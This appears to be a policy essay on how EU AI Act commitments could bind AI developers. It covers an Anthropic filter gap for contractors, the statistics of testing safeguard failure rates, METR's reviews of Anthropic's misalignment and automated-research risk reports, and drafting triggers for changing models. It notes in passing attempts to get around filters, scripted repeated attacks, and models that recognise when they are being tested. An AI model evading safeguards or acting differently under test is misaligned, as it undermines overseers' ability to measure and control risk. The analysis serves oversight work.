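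Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse. It used another of its models to search the contractors' messages, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the deliberate attempts. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it concluded that other, similar faults were now more likely to exist. It revised its February risk estimate from "very low" to "low".

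Whether such a gap would breach a commitment depends on the commitment's exact wording. A promise to filter "all traffic" would have covered the contractors, but a promise to protect "all deployed products" might not have, so the company could have kept it while tens of thousands of people used an unfiltered model.

Anthropic learned of another fault in the same platforms from an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which ran without the biological filters for about two weeks of the period when they had access. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Contractors and employees may notice problems that no outside test can detect, so a commitment should give them a protected way to contact the trustee or the AI Office.

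### Keeping failures below 1 in 1,000

Suppose a developer promises that its filter will fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3,000 independent tests without a single failure. If the filter really failed once in 1,000 times, the chance of getting through *n* tests without a failure would be 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. That chance falls to 5% when

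n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

If the tester finds one failure, the number of tests needed rises to about 4,700.

A good filter can miss this standard by bad luck. One that fails once in 10,000 times, ten times better than promised, still has about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 tests. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 1 in 1,000, the tester would need at least seven failures in 3,000 tests. One to six failures would prove neither compliance nor a breach.

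The commitment therefore has to settle who bears the burden of proof. If the developer must prove that the failure rate is below the limit, one failure means it must run more tests. If the Commission must prove a breach, it will usually be unable to do so even for a filter that fails twice as often as promised, because that filter would produce only six failures on average. Since a fine requires proof, the Commission would do better to make the developer promise a test result ("no failures in 3,000 tests, or at most one in 4,750") than a true failure rate, which nobody can observe.

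The tests must also be independent of one another. Three thousand rewordings of 30 questions are closer to 30 independent tests than to 3,000. If all the rewordings of a question succeed or fail together, a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10.

Each new version needs its own tests. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Four models would require 12,000 tests for a single safeguard. If an expert needed five minutes to judge each answer, the judging would take 1,000 hours, enough to occupy nearly four people full time for seven weeks. The AI Office's evaluation unit, which had 36 staff in July, has to cover several developers and many kinds of risk.

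An AI model could judge the answers much faster, but it would make mistakes. If it missed half the failures, the tester would need about 6,000 clean results instead of 3,000 to support the same claim. Experts would have to check a sample of its judgements to find out how many failures it missed.

A commitment could also vary the number of tests with the size of the change. About 300 tests without a failure show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, which is enough to catch a filter that an update has broken badly. A developer could run 300 tests on every small update and 3,000 on every new model. But somebody has to decide which changes are small. A developer might weaken the filter without changing it, because a new model may phrase a dangerous answer in a new way that the filter misses.

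### Why test results may not represent real use

A filter can comfortably meet the limit on its failure rate and still fail against a persistent attacker. The rate is measured on requests the tester chose, while real attackers choose different ones, keep trying, and share what works. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, someone who used a script to try 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

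Published tests can also end up in developers' training data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 64 of the tasks in one of METR's collections, about 34%, have public solutions. It is unclear how many of these were among the 97 tasks METR used in a well-known measure of AI progress. A model that has seen the answers will look more capable than it is. This error is more dangerous in tests of safeguards, because a filter trained on published attacks will seem better at stopping new ones than it is. Testers therefore need some tests that the developer has never seen, but running a test on the developer's systems could reveal it. The Commission's power to have the developer's logging switched off should help prevent this.

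People can read too much into even a sound measurement. METR's best-known measure, the "time horizon", compares AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. One of its main authors warned in a METR note (2026) that many people overstate its precision and mistake it for the length of time an AI can work on its own. A commitment not to release any model with a time horizon above 100 hours would look precise, but the parties could argue for months about whether a particular model had exceeded that limit.

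Test conditions may differ from those in use. Cybersecurity evaluations normally run without the released product's safeguards, to find the worst the model can do. Customers may connect a model to tools and data that the testers never tried. Some models also show signs of recognising tests, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its own assessment.

Samples of real use would avoid some of these problems. The European Commission's procedural rules of July 2026 provide for developers to share information in real time or near real time, using a method and for a period set by the Commission. A developer might send daily counts of blocked requests for each version and access route. A sudden fall to zero on one route would suggest that someone had switched off the filter there. The counts would not include dangerous requests the filter missed, so they would supplement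 the tests rather than replace them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best recent evidence on outside verification comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

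Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

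If the risk is low because a model's abilities are limited, it can rise with the next model even if the company keeps every safeguard unchanged. A binding promise to "maintain current safeguards" would then protect people less with each release. A promise to "keep the risk low" would still address the problem, but METR's experts could not confirm from the company's own report that the company was keeping that promise.

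METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, had a similar result. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's report did not establish this. Among other things, the reviewers objected to a small staff survey in which the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". They agreed with the conclusion largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. By the time the review was published, Anthropic had given selected organisations a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

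In November, METR had much better access and reached a more specific result. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

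According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report described a significant gain in research speed from AI that fell short of a doubling. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If a commitment had set the limit at exactly two, the company could have reported compliance, and the Commission could hardly have proved otherwise. Yet the public would have understood the situation better if Anthropic had called the speed-up roughly twofold.

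METR's reviews also take time. The October review appeared 14 weeks after the date Anthropic's assessment applied to, and METR had published its check of Mythos 5.1 in the meantime. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a separate pilot, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access for an assessment covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. The results appeared about nine weeks after that period ended. A company releasing models at Google DeepMind's autumn pace could have released five while it waited for them.

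AI reviewers could be much faster. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it review a draft of the section on misalignment. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. It criticised one part of the draft as more reassuring than the full record supported, and Anthropic published the criticism. Because a regulator could hardly rely on a company's own model to check that company, it could use several models from different developers to search the records, then have people examine what the models found.

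All this evidence comes from a company that invited the reviewers in and mostly published what they wrote. A developer that had accepted commitments to avoid a fine might answer fewer questions.

### Writing commitments for models that change

The most important clause defines which models the commitment covers. It could include every model or update that the company releases or uses internally and that is at least as capable as the model that prompted the case. A 2025 pilot assessment by Anthropic, which METR reviewed, was meant to extend to future models within a set scope. A commitment could do the same, and could also treat a new model as covered unless the company shows that it falls outside that scope.

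A developer may resist obligations for models it has not yet designed, and may offer weaker terms in return. The parties could reduce this resistance by letting the developer replace a safeguard with one that protects at least as well. The old safeguard would stay in place until the AI Office approved the new one.

Fixed review dates are simple but can easily be too slow. At the pace Google DeepMind released models in the autumn, an annual review would come after about 30 models, though many might be minor. It makes more sense to tie reviews to events, such as the first model that improves by a set amount on agreed tests, and also to hold one every six months. The six-month reviews would catch changes that do not depend on a release, such as a new way to get past filters.

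The AI Act's procedural rules already allow the Commission to reopen some cases if a measure proves ineffective or a model's risks change significantly, but a company could argue at length about what is significant. A commitment can name more precise triggers:

- a model fails the agreed test
- a model does so well on the agreed tests that they no longer reveal its limits
- a safeguard was off for more than a day on any route
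- the company changes a danger threshold in its own safety framework

The last trigger would have mattered in 2026, when Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give such people significant help but judged that the models did not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but a binding commitment should state the limit itself. If it referred only to "the threshold in the company's framework", the company could change its own legal limit.

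A trigger also needs an immediate consequence, because otherwise the old terms could stay in force through months of talks. For example, the developer might have to keep its existing safeguards and hold back any more capable model until the two sides agree on a new test. That would give it a strong reason to negotiate quickly, which it usually lacks once a case is closed.

Independent experts may be hard to find. When the European Commission appoints experts to evaluate a model, it has to take into account any contracts they had with AI providers during at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically exclude them, but critics could question the independence of the people who know the models best. METR has recently worked with four of the largest developers, and Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture. The Commission can keep a standing list of experts and appoint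 from it without a new selection, which would save time when a model is about to come out.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. A repeatable test lets the next expert check whether a result changed because of the model or the tester. That is a good reason for experts to store the questions, settings and scoring rules for each version of the model where the developer cannot see them.

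Incident reports should cover faults even when no harm is found. The eleven months without a filter might never have qualified as a serious incident, since Anthropic found no clear misuse. A commitment could require a report whenever a safeguard or its logging was off, whether or not anyone exploited the gap. Developers should also have to keep raw transcripts for a set period, because Anthropic needed them to reconstruct what had happened. Storing millions of conversations creates a privacy risk, so the commitment would need to limit who can read them and for how long.

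### Orders and broad duties

Better drafting makes commitments last longer, but a supporter of settlement could fairly object that drift is not a reason to prefer formal findings, because it also affects the orders that follow them. If the Commission ordered a developer to repair a filter and the next model relied on a different safeguard, the order would be as outdated as a promise about the filter. A more general order to reduce the risk adequately would still apply, but the parties would have to argue about what was adequate. The Commission would also need the same 3,000 tests to find out whether the new safeguard worked.

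A broad legal duty may outlast both negotiated commitments and formal findings. The safety duties in Article 55 of the AI Act apply to every model with systemic risk, whatever safeguards it uses and whether or not anyone has negotiated over it, so they don't need amending when a developer changes its filter. They also allow the Commission to rely on more than a failure rate. A test with four failures in 3,000 proves little by itself, but the Commission could add that the company had skipped its own checks or rejected a cheap improvement.

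A broad duty is flexible, but the Commission must prove its case afresh for each breach, including what the company should have done. Under a commitment, it only has to show that the company missed a step it had promised to take. That advantage could last for years for access and testing procedures, which can stay much the same from one model to the next. But a numerical limit on one kind of failure may be out of date within months, and the Commission would then have to rely on the broad duty anyway.
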